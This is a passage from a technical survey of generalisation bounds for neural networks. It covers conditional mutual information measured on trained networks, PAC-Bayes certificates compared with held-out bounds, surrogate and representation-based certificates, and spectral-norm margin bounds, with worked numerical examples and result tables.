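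Kim and colleagues merged seven versions of a CLIP image classifier with 88 million weights, using 100 labelled examples of a new task. They excluded the version fine-tuned on that task, which could already have learned from those examples. For MNIST, the merged model had a test error of 13.4% and a certificate of 37.4%. On four other datasets, the certificates ranged from 53% to 84%. These figures come from a rerun that averaged over 1,000 random draws of the coefficients. The main experiments used only ten draws, for which Hoeffding's inequality would add 39 percentage points at 95% confidence. The main results omit three of the eight datasets, on which merging failed to learn the task.

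The same approach gave certificates below 100% for Mistral-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, on 15 reasoning tasks. Seven of the tasks have only two possible answers, so a certificate must be below 50% to show that the model does better than random guessing, and only three of the seven were.

Most of these certificates cover a merged model with random coefficients. Restricting the coefficients to a finite grid gives a certificate for one fixed merged model, but the bound is somewhat looser.

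## Conditional mutual information measured on trained networks

The certificates in the last two sections use a KL divergence or a code length that one can calculate for a particular network. CMI depends on how a learner responds to many different training sets, so measuring it means training many networks. Researchers have made this feasible by recording the networks' outputs instead of their weights.

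### Why the weights are the wrong thing to record

The CMI bound depends on how much information the predictor h gives about the n coin flips, given the supersample. For a network, h is a vector of thousands or millions of weights. If training is deterministic, two different sets of coin flips almost always lead to different weights, so the weights identify the flips. The CMI then reaches its maximum, n ln 2, and the square-root bound is 118% however well the network generalises.

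Random initialisation could lower the CMI, but counting how often each weight vector occurs under each setting of the coins would not show this, because no weight vector ever occurs twice. Weights can also contain information that never affects a prediction, as with the threshold learner that encoded its training set in the later digits of its threshold.

The proof of the square-root bound suggests a remedy, because it uses h only through the loss differences dᵢ(h). One can therefore replace h with anything that determines those differences. By the data processing inequality, the replacement reveals no more about the coins than the weights do. Let Oᵢ be whatever one records about pair i. For a loss between 0 and 1,

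E[R(h) − R̂(h)] ≤ (1/n) Σ E_{z̃}[ √( 2·I(Oᵢ; Uᵢ | Z̃ = z̃) ) ]

Harutyunyan, Raginsky and colleagues (2021), in *Information-theoretic generalization bounds for black-box learning algorithms*, proved this bound for the network's predictions on the two members of each pair. Hellström and Durisi (2022), in *A New Family of Generalization Bounds Using Samplewise Evaluated CMI*, proved it for the two losses, building on a quantity that Steinke and Zakynthinou defined. Wang and Mao (2023), in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds from Supersamples*, replaced the two losses with their difference.

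| Recorded for each pair | Name | Possible values with ten classes and error as the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Two predicted labels | Functional CMI | 100 |
| Two losses | Evaluated CMI | 4 |
| Loss on the second member minus loss on the first | Loss-difference CMI | 3 |

Each row is a function of the row above, given the true labels, so the information cannot increase from one row to the next. Harutyunyan and colleagues also proved that recording several pairs jointly never tightens the bound, so the single-pair version, which is the easiest to estimate, is also the tightest.

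The record must cover both members of the pair. If a learner memorises its training examples and gives the same answer to everything else, its predictions on the ghost examples alone contain no information about the coins, although its generalisation gap may be large.

Recording predictions also extends the VC result for CMI from one specially constructed learner to every learner that picks a classifier from a class of VC dimension d. The functional CMI of any such learner is at most d ln(2en/d), provided that 2n is larger than d + 1. The class used by the threshold learner that hides its data has d = 1, so at n = 60,000 the learner's functional CMI is at most 12.7 nats, while the CMI of its threshold is 41,589 nats. The bound on its average generalisation gap falls from 118% to 2.1%.

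### One pair by hand

Take error as the loss, and consider a network that never makes a training error but misclassifies 10% of new examples. With probability 90%, it classifies both members of a pair correctly and the loss difference is 0. This tells an observer nothing about the coin. With probability 10%, it misclassifies the ghost example, and the sign of the difference shows which member that was. The information is therefore

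I(dᵢ; Uᵢ) = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × ln 2 ≈ 0.069 nats

Dividing by ln 2 gives back the population risk of 10%. Wang and Mao proved that this always holds for error rates when the training error is zero:

E[R(h)] = (1/n) Σ I(dᵢ; Uᵢ) / ln 2

They compare the pair to a communication channel that transmits the coin flip. The channel loses the flip whenever the two losses are equal.

Training errors make the loss difference a less reliable guide to which example was in the training set. Suppose the network misclassifies only the ghost example in 10% of pairs, only the training example in 2%, and never both. The difference is then nonzero in 12% of pairs, and its sign correctly identifies the ghost example in five-sixths of them. A nonzero difference reduces the uncertainty about the coin from 0.693 to 0.451 nats, so the information is 0.12 × 0.243 ≈ 0.029 nats. The square-root bound on the gap is √(2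 × 0.029) ≈ 24%, while the true gap is 8%.

These calculations don't account for which photographs are in the pair. Wang and Mao proved that the square-root bound also holds with this unconditional information, which is never larger than the average information given the supersample. Suppose 20% of pairs contain one hard photograph, which the network gets right only after training on it, and all other photographs are easy. The population risk is still 10%. But someone who knows the photographs can also infer the coin flip from a difference of 0 in one of these pairs, because it means the network trained on the hard photograph. The average information given the supersample is therefore 0.139 nats, twice the unconditional information.

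The bound given the supersample is nevertheless smaller here, at 0.2 × √(2 ln 2) ≈ 24% compared with 37% for the unconditional version, because it takes the square root for each pair before averaging. In other cases the unconditional version can be smaller.

### Bounds for networks with little training error

A square-root bound is wasteful for networks that fit nearly all of their training data. Hellström and Durisi derived a binary KL form for these cases. If Ī is the average information per pair from the two losses, then

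kl( R̂ ‖ (R̂ + R)/2 ) ≤ Ī

where R̂ and R are averages over training runs. The second argument is the midpoint of the two risks because, for a fixed pair of losses, a fresh coin flip would pick a training loss equal to their mean on average. With R̂ = 0 the bound becomes R ≤ 2 − 2e^{−Ī}. They also extended the sharper bound for learners that never make a training error to this setting, R ≤ Ī/ln 2.

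Wang and Mao went back to a single loss, since a bound on R minus a multiple of R̂ requires more than the loss difference. Let J be the average information that the loss on one member of a pair reveals about the coin. Then

R ≤ (1 + C₁)·R̂ + J/C₂

for any positive C₁ and C₂ with e^{2C₂} + e^{−2C₂(C₁+1)} ≤ 2. This needs no Bernstein condition, unlike the route through excess risk. If every pair behaves as in the two cases above, the bounds on the population risk, which is 10% in both, are as follows.

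| Bound | Training error 0% | Training error 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Square root, unconditional | 37.2% | 26.1% |
| Binary KL | 13.4% | 12.7% |
| Zero-training-error form | 10.0% | does not apply |
| Single loss, best C₁ and C₂ | 10.4% | 10.3% |

The zero-training-error form of the bound is invalid if the networks make any training errors. In the right-hand column it would give 4.2%, less than half the true risk.

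### Estimating the information by counting

All three groups used the same procedure:

1. Draw 2n labelled examples at random from a dataset and arrange them in pairs.
2. Flip n coins, train a network on the n chosen examples, and record its predictions or losses on all 2n.
3. Repeat step 2 with the same pairs and new coins, k₂ times in total.
4. For each pair, count how often each observation occurred with each result of the coin, and put these frequencies into the formula for mutual information.
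5. Repeat everything for k₁ supersamples and average the resulting bounds.

Counting tends to overestimate the information. Suppose that in 30 runs a network misclassifies one member of a pair exactly once, for reasons unrelated to the coin. The error occurs with only one result of the coin, so it looks fully informative in the counts. If the coin landed 15 times on each side, the estimate is 0.024 nats, and this pair contributes 22 percentage points to the average in the square-root bound instead of zero. If 5% of pairs have such an error, the bound rises by about 1.1 percentage points. The overestimate shrinks like 1/k₂.

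It also depends on how many values an observation can take. With ten classes, two predicted labels and a coin have 200 possible combinations, far more than 40 runs can cover, while a loss difference and a coin have only six.

Like any CMI bound, the result limits an average over training runs and does not certify any one network. The numbers are also estimates from a handful of supersamples, with no stated confidence level. Hellström and Durisi proved a version that holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the supersample and the coins, but it depends on the joint distribution of all 2n losses, which nobody can estimate by counting. Tail bounds that use one pair at a time are typically loose.

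The measurement also needs a lot of data. At n = 20,000 it requires 40,000 labelled images, and each network trains on only half of them. Counting a network's errors on the other half would certify its error rate with a margin of 0.9 percentage points at 95% confidence.

### Experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Hellström and Durisi's 2020 fast-rate bounds were an early application of conditional information to neural networks. The bounds used information in the weights and were nonvacuous for some networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. They were vacuous for networks trained on random labels.

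Harutyunyan and colleagues set up the two tasks that later work reused. In the first, a four-layer convolutional network with about 200,000 weights learns to tell the digits 4 and 9 apart. In the second, a ResNet-50 with about 24 million weights, pretrained on ImageNet, learns to classify CIFAR-10 images.

| Task | Training examples n | Supersamples × coin vectors | Networks per value of n |
|---|---|---|---|
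| MNIST, 4 against 9 | 75; 250; 1,000; 4,000 | 5 × 30 | 150 |
| CIFAR-10, in the 2021 study | 1,000; 5,000; 20,000 | 1 × 40 | 40 |
| CIFAR-10, in the 2022 and 2023 studies | up to 20,000 | 2 × 40 | 80 |

On MNIST, the functional CMI bound was nonvacuous even with 75 training examples. Making each layer four times wider, which brought the network to about three million weights, left the results largely unchanged. With 4,000 examples, the wider network's generalisation gap was about 1%. Training used a fixed random seed, so any bound based on the weights would have been vacuous or infinite.

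On CIFAR-10 the bound was about three times the generalisation gap at every sample size. With n = 20,000 the gap was 5% and the bound was 16%. If the mutual information were the same for every pair, a 16% bound would mean 0.013 nats per pair, about 2% of the information in a fair coin flip.

The same study compared the functional CMI bound with a weight-based bound designed for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a noisy form of SGD. After one epoch (one pass through 20,000 CIFAR-10 images), the generalisation gap was about 2%, the functional CMI bound about 10% and the weight-based bound about 45%. On MNIST, the weight-based bound was tighter for the first 12 epochs but then became very large, while the functional CMI bound followed the gap closely once the test accuracy levelled off.

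Early in training, the functional CMI bound was large although the generalisation gap was tiny. Part of the reason may be that predictions can reveal which examples a network trained on even if its error rates on training and unseen examples are similar. Hellström and Durisi, who saw the same pattern in a bound based on losses, suggest that overestimated information may also contribute. A network makes more mistakes early in training, and each stray mistake inflates the estimate.

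Hellström and Durisi repeated these experiments with their own bounds. On both datasets, the binary KL form was significantly tighter than the square-root form. For n up to 1,000 on MNIST, every network reached zero training error, so the zero-training-error form applied and was the tightest. At n = 4,000, some networks made training errors, so that form no longer applied.

They also randomised the MNIST labels, first for half of the images and then for all of them. The networks still fitted their training sets almost perfectly. With all labels random, the true error is 50%, so the losses must carry at least 0.35 nats of information per pair, half of the maximum. The estimated bounds rose with the error and were fairly reasonable at every level of randomisation, whereas a bound that depends only on the architecture and n stays the same however many labels are randomised.

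In a further test they varied the learning rate, width and depth of the MNIST network. The settings with the lowest and highest bounds also had the lowest and highest test errors. The differences were clear at n = 75 and small at n = 4,000.

Wang and Mao began with linear classifiers on synthetic data, which train fast enough to allow 5,000 runs per setting. The bound given the supersample was tighter than the unconditional one when a linear classifier could separate the classes, but looser when the classes overlapped. With ten overlapping classes, only the unconditional loss-difference bound stayed nonvacuous at every sample size, while the binary KL bound was always vacuous.

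For the networks, they replaced the extra multiple of the training loss in their single-loss bound with a measure of sharpness:

F = R̂ − (1 − λ²) · (1/n) Σ E[pᵢ²]

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, and pᵢ is the probability that a network misclassifies example i after training on it and other random examples. F is the flatness term of Yang and colleagues, with the variation across training runs in place of a posterior. The resulting bound was significantly tighter than the binary KL bound on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

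The sharpness term does not seem to be the cause. The proof requires the condition on C₁ and C₂ to hold with C₁λ² in place of C₁, and F is never smaller than λ²R̂, so the plain single-loss bound with the best constants is always at least as tight as the proven sharpness bound. Wang and Mao's experiments used a looser closed form of the plain bound, R̂ + 4J + 4√(R̂J), which was slightly weaker than the binary KL bound. The hand-worked pair with 2% training error gives the same order, with bounds of 15.2% for the closed form, 12.7% for binary KL and 10.3% for the single-loss bound with the best constants.

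The largest network in these experiments, ResNet-50, started from pretrained weights. The 2021 experiments took two to three days on 16 GPUs. Training a large language model from scratch 40 times to estimate one bound would take an impractical amount of computation.

### Exact bounds

Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Exactly Tight Information-theoretic Generalization Bounds via Binary Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, remove the remaining slack for any bounded loss. They convert each loss into a 0 or a 1, for example by drawing a random number r between 0 and 1 and recording a 1 if r is at most the loss. A loss of 0.3 then becomes a 1 with probability 30%, so its expected value and the average gap do not change.

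Consider the converted loss on one member of a pair. If the network trained on that member, the loss is a coin that lands on 1 with probability R̂, and otherwise with probability R. For a learner that treats all its examples alike, the information about the coin flip is therefore

J = ½·kl(R̂‖m) + ½·kl(R‖m),  with m = (R̂ + R)/2

The right-hand side is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities R and R̂. This is the average of their KL divergences from a coin that lands heads with probability (R + R̂)/2. It increases as R rises above R̂, so J and R̂ determine R when R is above R̂. In the example with 2% training error, J is 0.0154 nats, and the only matching risk above 2% is 10%.

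This equation does not make R easier to estimate, because estimating J requires the losses on the ghost examples, and their average is already an estimate of R. It is more useful in proofs, where one can bound J by other means. Dong and colleagues use it for certain optimisation problems in which earlier information bounds failed.

*On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors* (2026) contains a similar exact result for the leave-m-out supersample. Lu and colleagues also condition on one example of the supersample instead of all of them, which can tighten the bounds in numerical comparisons on simple learning problems, such as averaging 0s and 1s. *Generalization Bounds via Vector-Valued $L_p$ Correlation $V_\alpha$* (2026) applies the conversion to both losses of a pair and replaces mutual information with another measure of dependence. Only pairs whose converted losses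 differ contribute to its bound. A later section covers a 2026 lower limit on the loss-difference CMI.

### Memorised facts and hallucination

Low information about the coins is good for generalisation, but a model that must recall arbitrary facts needs high information about them. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses CMI to study hallucination, meaning plausible but false statements by a language model. In its setup, a random n of N candidate claims are true. The model trains on all the true claims, then scores every claim on how likely it is to be true. Because the true claims are chosen at random, no rule can separate them from the false ones, and the model has to memorise which claims were in its training data.

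Suppose the scores contain at most R nats of information per fact about which claims are true (this R is not the population risk). If the model accepts a fraction α of the true claims, then in the limit where true claims are rare, it accepts at least a fraction

exp( −(R + h(α))/α )

of the false ones, where h(α) = −α ln α − (1 − α) ln(1 − α). With 3 nats per fact, a model that accepts every true claim also accepts at least 5% of the false ones. For a birthday with 364 wrong dates, that is about 18 wrong dates. Raising the threshold so that the model accepts only 80% of true claims lowers the minimum to 1.3%, but no threshold removes it. To get down to one wrong date while accepting every true one, the model needs about 5.9 nats per fact, which is the information needed to pick one date out of 365.

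Real knowledge also contains rules. Xu and colleagues split the information a model holds about its data into three parts: the rules, the facts that the rules do not determine, and the memory of which examples were in the training set. Only the last part corresponds to overfitting. If the total is limited, learning more complex rules leaves less room for facts, so a model can have a small generalisation gap and still hallucinate. In controlled experiments on relational data, adding facts that follow from rules did not necessarily help the model tell true arbitrary facts from false ones. Larger models eased the conflict between rules and facts, but Xu and colleagues describe that evidence as qualitative.

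## Certificates compared with held-out data

The tightest PAC-Bayes certificates for networks with noisy weights come from training a prior on part of the data and computing the bound on the remaining examples, which could instead have served as a test set. Picard-Weibel and colleagues compared the two uses for fourteen published results. They also proved that, for most PAC-Bayes bounds, the best possible certificate depends only on how well networks drawn from the prior fit the training data.

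### Fourteen published certificates

The results come from Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues' work on risk certificates and a follow-up paper. For each result, Picard-Weibel and colleagues computed the KL form of the held-out bound for the network at the centre of the prior, assuming that its error rate on the examples left out of prior training equalled its test error. All the bounds hold with 96.5% confidence.

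| Dataset and network | Examples left for the bound | Test error | Held-out bound | PAC-Bayes certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 1,840 | 7.7% | 9.4% | 14.0% |
| Bioresponse | 1,500 | 26.1% | 29.1% | 31.8% |
| Har | 4,119 | 2.4% | 3.1% | 3.5% |
| Electricity | 18,124 | 22.1% | 22.9% | 22.3% |
| Mammography | 4,473 | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| MNIST, follow-up paper | 30,000 | 2.5% | 2.7% | 3.4% |
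| MNIST, fully connected | 30,000 | 2.02% | 2.24% | 2.79% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 30,000 | 1.04% | 1.20% | 1.55% |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers, 50% for the prior | 30,000 | 25.2% | 25.8% | 29.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers, 70% | 18,000 | 21.7% | 22.5% | 23.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 13 layers, 50% | 30,000 | 19.1% | 19.7% | 21.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 13 layers, 70% | 18,000 | 15.8% | 16.5% | 17.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers, 50% | 30,000 | 16.9% | 17.4% | 19.5% |
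| CIFAR-10, 15 layers, 70% | 18,000 | 14.9% | 15.6% | 16.7% |

The held-out bound was lower in thirteen of the fourteen cases, all except Electricity, and the median difference was 1.1 percentage points. The counts for CIFAR-10 look too high, because half of its 50,000 training images is 25,000 and 30% is 15,000. Correcting them would raise the held-out bounds for CIFAR-10 by less than 0.1 percentage points.

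The complexity term of the PAC-Bayes bound contains ln(2√n/δ), which is 9.2 nats for 30,000 examples, while the held-out bound contains only ln(1/δ), or 3.4 nats. For the convolutional MNIST network, the certificate would be 1.31% even if the posterior equalled the prior, making the KL divergence zero. To beat the held-out bound, the posterior must reduce the error by enough to offset both the larger logarithmic term and its own KL divergence, but in these experiments it hardly moved from the prior.

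A PAC-Bayes certificate leaves all the data available for training, whereas a held-out bound covers a network that never learned from the held-out examples. This advantage matters most when data are scarce, but the held-out bound was also tighter on Spambase and Bioresponse, by 4.6 and 2.7 points, with fewer than 2,000 examples left for the bound. The advantage is greater for priors that use no data, since the bound can then use every example, but those certificates are much looser. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues' convolutional MNIST network had a certificate of 21.7% with a prior that used no data and 1.55% with a trained one.

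### Why only the prior's training errors matter

The theorem covers every bound that depends on the posterior Q only through its average training error R̂(Q) and a divergence from the prior P, such as KL(Q‖P), and that does not fall when the divergence rises. McAllester's, Maurer's and Catoni's bounds all have this form.

Redistributing a posterior's weight in proportion to the prior among predictors with equal training error never worsens its certificate. Each group of such predictors keeps its total weight, so the average training error stays the same. The divergence from the prior cannot increase, because departing from the prior's proportions within a group only adds to it.

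A learner looking for the best certificate therefore only has to choose how much weight to give each value of the training error. The Gibbs posterior does this by reweighting the prior with exp(−λR̂(h)). Two classes of predictors have the same best certificate if their priors produce the same distribution of training errors, even if one class has two predictors and the other has every setting of a million weights.

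The earlier example had n = 500 and two predictors, one that made no errors and one that was wrong half the time, and its certificate was 6.2%. The certificate would be the same for two million equally weighted networks if half of them made no errors on the sample and the rest were wrong on 50% of it. If the networks that made no errors had only a thousandth of the prior's weight, the certificate at the same λ would be 12.4%.

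The example also shows that PAC-Bayes can give a better certificate than the prior's own. The average training error under the prior is 25%, so a held-out bound on the prior would exceed 25%. Picard-Weibel and colleagues contrast this with a simpler method that certifies one starting predictor and adds a penalty for moving away from it, assuming a limit on how fast the loss changes with distance. They prove that this method never improves on the starting predictor's own certificate.

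The theorem implies that a certificate can be better for real labels than for random labels only if the prior already favours networks that fit real labels better than random labels.

The theorem may also explain why the KL divergence did not grow with the size of the network in experiments by Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, a result that surprised them. For the best posterior, the divergence compares two distributions over error rates, and an error rate is a single number however many weights the network has. With trained priors, larger networks also start with lower errors, so the posterior gains less by moving away from the prior. This explanation is only approximate for Gaussian posteriors, which are not optimal.

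### How much prior weight a certificate needs

Moving prior weight to predictors with lower training error never worsens the best certificate, so any target certificate requires a minimum amount of weight on good predictors. For Catoni's linear bound, Picard-Weibel and colleagues proved that certifying an error of G requires the prior to put a weight of at least

α · exp(−2G²n) / δ

on predictors with training error at most G/(1 − α), for every α between 0 and 1.

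The exponent comes from the bound's complexity term. With the best λ, Catoni's bound is R̂(Q) + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)). If the posterior makes no training errors, the divergence KL(Q‖P) can be at most 2nG² − ln(1/δ) for the bound to be at most G. For G = 1.5%, n = 60,000 and δ = 0.035, this is 27 − 3.35 = 23.65 nats. A posterior confined to a set of prior probability p has a divergence of at least ln(1/p) nats, so p must be at least about 5.3 × 10⁻¹¹.

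If the posterior is allowed to make some errors, the theorem requires a weight of more than 5.3 × 10⁻¹² on predictors with less than 1.65% training error. A numerical calculation in the same paper gives a stricter condition, a weight of 5.3 × 10⁻¹¹ on predictors with less than 1% error.

These probabilities are tiny, but a prior that contains no information about the data would have difficulty reaching them. If classifiers drawn from it guessed every MNIST label at random, the chance of an error rate below 1.65% would be less than 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰. If every classifier instead sorted the images perfectly into the ten digits but assigned the digits' names at random, it would get all the names right with probability 1/10!, or 2.8 × 10⁻⁷, which is high enough. If it sorted the images into 20 equal groups, two per digit, and named each group independently, one wrong name would cause a 5% error, already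 above 1.65%. All 20 names would have to be right, which has probability 10⁻²⁰, far below the required probability.

Random neural networks may be worse than these idealised sorters. The outputs of very wide networks with random Gaussian weights become insensitive to the input as depth grows, so a prior over such networks would give loose or vacuous bounds.

However, the required prior weight depends heavily on the choice of Catoni's linear bound. Picard-Weibel and colleagues acknowledge that tighter bounds would need less prior weight, but they do not calculate how much. With the binary KL bound, a posterior with no training errors can have a divergence of about 897 nats and still certify 1.5%, which lowers the required weight from about 10⁻¹¹ to about 10⁻³⁹⁰. For the prior with 20 randomly named groups, a posterior on the correct naming has a divergence of 46 nats. Catoni's linear bound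 gives 2.0% for this posterior, while the binary KL bound gives 0.09%.

The MNIST threshold therefore comes mostly from the looseness of one bound. The theorem about the distribution of training errors also applies to the binary KL form and is the stronger part of the criticism.

### Replies to the theorem

Priors that favour compressible networks are independent of the data and still give nonvacuous certificates, so they must put enough weight on networks that fit real data. Picard-Weibel and colleagues accept this, but credit the certificates to the idea that networks which generalise are compressible. In their view, PAC-Bayes only quantifies that idea. This is fair, although converting a measured code length into a valid error bound is useful in itself.

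Some bounds fall outside the theorem because they use more than the average training error. These include bounds that use the variance of the losses and a 2023 bound based on coin-betting, which treats the losses as outcomes that a gambler bets on. Variance alone adds little for classification, because the training error q already determines a predictor's loss variance, q(1 − q). Mhammedi and colleagues' bound compares the posterior's mistakes with those of reference predictors, so it can distinguish between predictors with equal error rates. Picard-Weibel and colleagues recommend that the learning objective include such information about which predictors generalise.

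### Certificates from a partition of the data

Other certificates avoid the KL term. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, aimed to certify a trained network without adding noise or compressing it. They divide the space of examples into K cells, chosen without using the training set or the network, and count the training examples in each cell. The certificate is the training error plus a penalty computed from these counts, n, K and the confidence level.

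They applied this to 30 pretrained ImageNet classifiers with up to 645 million weights, using 1,281,167 training images and 200 cells. The penalty depended on how they chose the centres of the cells:

| Cell centres | Penalty added to the training error |
|---|---|
| Random points in the space of images | 36.7 points |
| Random points in the feature space of a pretrained ResNet-18 | 32.0 points |
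| Clusters of ImageNet validation images | 26.5 points |

A large vision transformer had a training error of 3.5%, a test error of 20.3% and a lowest certificate of 30.0%. Than and Phan report that the bound is vacuous below roughly ten thousand examples.

The theorem cannot be correct, because the penalty depends on neither the network nor the labels. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet with random labels to a training error of 4.8%. Its error on new images with random labels would be 99.9%, but these penalties would give certificates between 31% and 42%. A lookup table that memorises its sample and is wrong everywhere else is another counterexample.

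Than and Phan's mistake is in the step they describe as their key novelty. They fix the trained network and then treat the training examples as fresh draws, although the learner chose the network because it fitted those examples. All 30 certificates exceed the networks' test errors, but this is weak evidence for the theorem. The largest gap between training and test error in their table is 17 points, so adding any constant above 17 points to the training errors would have had the same result.

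### Certificates through a surrogate

A valid way to certify an unmodified network f is to find a second predictor h that is easier to certify. The network can be wrong only where h is wrong or where the two disagree, so

R(f) ≤ R(h) + Pr[ f(x) ≠ h(x) ]

*Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) estimates the last term on inputs that neither predictor used in training. Disagreement does not depend on the correct answer, so these inputs need no labels. The exact binomial bound turns the number of disagreements into an upper limit on this term. Any valid bound can be used to certify h.

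Several kinds of surrogate were used to certify a convolutional network with 0.5% test error on MNIST and a ResNet-18 with 5.8% test error on CIFAR-10. The bounds hold with 99% probability.

| Surrogate | How they certified it | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on a random subset | Held-out bound on the remaining examples | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| Network trained on a subset chosen by a heuristic | Sample compression bound | 21.5% | 81.7% |
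| Pick-To-Learn, which builds up a small training set | Sample compression bound | 3.9% | 57.1% |
| Compressed adapter on a partly trained network | Code length | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| Network with noisy weights and a trained prior | PAC-Bayes | 4.8% | 28.1% |

The tightest certificates used a surrogate that was certified with held-out data. The sample compression bounds must also account for the choice of subset, since the learner could have picked one that looked good by chance. Bazinet and colleagues also computed the partition formula on these tasks and found it almost trivial, at 86.6% on MNIST and 90.6% on CIFAR-10.

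Adding the two terms gives a loose bound if the surrogate is worse than the network. The noisy surrogate for CIFAR-10 had a test error of 11.3% and a PAC-Bayes certificate of 14.0%. Its test error was 5.5 points above the network's, so the two must disagree on at least 5.5% of images. The bound adds this disagreement to the surrogate's error, even though the network is right on those images. With this surrogate, the bound therefore cannot fall below about 16.8%, nearly three times the network's test error.

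Bazinet and colleagues set aside about 9,000 CIFAR-10 training images to measure disagreement. These images have labels, and a held-out bound using them would certify the ResNet-18's error at about 6.6%. The surrogate method is useful when unlabelled inputs are plentiful and labels are expensive. It can also bound the difference in error between two models when neither has a certificate. In tests on Amazon reviews, it certified that the error rates of 4-bit versions of the language models DistilBERT and GPT-2 were within about 2 percentage points of the original models' rates.

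### Certificates from a network's representations

Göring and colleagues build their surrogate from the activations of the network's last hidden layer, which form each input's representation. A nearest-neighbour decoder, which has no weights of its own to train, classifies a new input by a majority vote among the k training examples with the closest representations.

The decoder's error on its own training examples would be misleading, so they use cross-fitting:

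1. Train the network to be certified on all n examples.
2. Split the examples into five folds. For each fold, train another network on the other four, in the same way, and build a decoder from its representations.
3. On the fold left out, measure how often the decoder is wrong.
4. On the same fold, measure how often the decoder disagrees with the network trained on the other four.
5. On separate unlabelled inputs, measure how often that network disagrees with the one trained on all the data.

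The binary KL bound converts the rates from steps 3 to 5 into upper limits, which add up to the certificate. The limits account for trying seven values of k and all five folds. The decoder's error measures whether examples of the same class lie close together in the representation, and its disagreement with the network measures whether the network's predictions follow that grouping. The last rate measures how much the predictions change when a fifth of the training data is left out.

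Step 5 needs fresh inputs, because the fully trained network has learned from every fold. Göring and colleagues use the standard test images without their labels. The last column below shows the KL form of the ordinary held-out bound that the 10,000 labelled test images would give. All the bounds hold with 95% probability.

| Dataset and network | Test error | Cross-fitting certificate | Held-out bound with test labels |
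|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ResNet-18 | 0.6% | 2.6% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 4.3% | 12.4% | 4.8% |
| CIFAR-10, small vision transformer | 12.3% | 31.9% | 13.1% |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 44.6% | 95.5% | 45.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 19.4% | 44.6% | 20.4% |
| CIFAR-100, small vision transformer | 37.1% | 99.3% | 38.3% |

For the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the three terms are 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%. They add up to only 8.7%, so they are probably the measured rates before the confidence margins, which add about 3 points. Göring and colleagues describe their CIFAR-100 results as the first nonvacuous certificates they know of for unmodified networks. Lotfi and colleagues' compression method had already given an error bound of 94.6% for a modified network, compared with an error of 99% for random guessing.

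The decoder makes the certificate looser than it needs to be. The examples in the left-out fold have labels, so one could count the errors of the network trained on the other four folds. The network can be wrong only where the decoder is wrong or the two disagree, so this count is never larger than the first two terms combined. If that ResNet-50 were wrong on 5% of the left-out images, a certificate using this count would be about 8%. The decoder is meant to help explain the error by separating the quality of the representation from how the network uses it.

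One experiment suggests why certificates based on noisy weights are loose. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every weight of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 reduced the network's accuracy to 67%, but a decoder using its noisy representations was still 84% accurate. The final layer was therefore more sensitive to noise than the representation, and a PAC-Bayes bound has to account for the errors of the whole noisy network.

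With a pretrained network whose weights stay fixed, only the decoder's error remains. Göring and colleagues used representations from DINOv2, an image model with 304 million weights trained without labels. They certified that the decoder's error was at most 1.4% on CIFAR-10 and 23.1% on ImageNet, where its measured errors were 0.9% and 20.9%. The decoder is a nearest-neighbour classifier, and the certificates are held-out bounds computed from labelled examples it did not use.

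## Experiments on whether the bounds track test error

The tightest certificates in the previous section mostly come from testing a network, or a stand-in for it, on examples it did not train on. They do little to explain why one network generalises better than another. A bound too large to certify anything could still help explain this if it rises and falls with the generalisation gap. If a higher learning rate shrinks the gap, for example, the bound should fall too. Several groups have tested this by training thousands of networks with different settings and checking whether ranking them by the bound matches ranking them by the true gap.

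In these experiments, a generalisation measure is any quantity computed from a trained network and its training data that should increase with the generalisation gap. Many measures are bounds without their constants, because multiplying by a constant does not change a ranking.

### Measuring how much noise a network tolerates

PAC-Bayes sharpness is a measure of how little weight noise a network tolerates. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, added Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation σ to every weight and found the largest σ that kept the average training error at or below 10%. A network in a flat region of weight space tolerates a large σ. If the prior has the same σ and its centre is w₀, the KL divergence is ‖w − w₀‖²/(2σ²), where ‖w − w₀‖ is the distance from w₀ to the trained weights. Apart from a small logarithmic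 term, the penalty in the square-root bound is then

√( ‖w − w₀‖² / (4σ²n) )

The penalty is proportional to the distance divided by the tolerated noise. If the distance is 50, σ is 0.05 and n is 50,000, the divergence is 500,000 nats and the penalty is 224%. A network at the same distance that tolerates twice as much noise has a penalty of 112%. Both bounds are vacuous, but they might still rank the two networks correctly.

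### Calculating the tolerance from spectral norms

In *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (2017), Behnam Neyshabur, Srinadh Bhojanapalli and Nathan Srebro calculated a safe noise level, instead of measuring one, using the spectral norm ‖W‖ of each layer's weight matrix. This norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The proof finds the largest noise that the margin allows, then computes the KL divergence at that noise level, as *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017) explains.

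For a ReLU network with L layers and inputs of length at most B, adding a noise matrix U_l to each weight matrix W_l moves the outputs by at most

e·B · Π‖W_l‖ · Σ( ‖U_l‖/‖W_l‖ )

provided that each ‖U_l‖ is at most ‖W_l‖/L. The proof chooses σ so that, with probability at least one half, no score moves by as much as a quarter of the margin γ. With a prior centred at zero, this leads to

R(h) ≤ R̂_γ(h) + C·√( (B²L²k·ln(Lk)·Φ + ln(Ln/δ)) / (γ²n) ),  with Φ = Π‖W_l‖² · Σ( ‖W_l‖_F²/‖W_l‖² )

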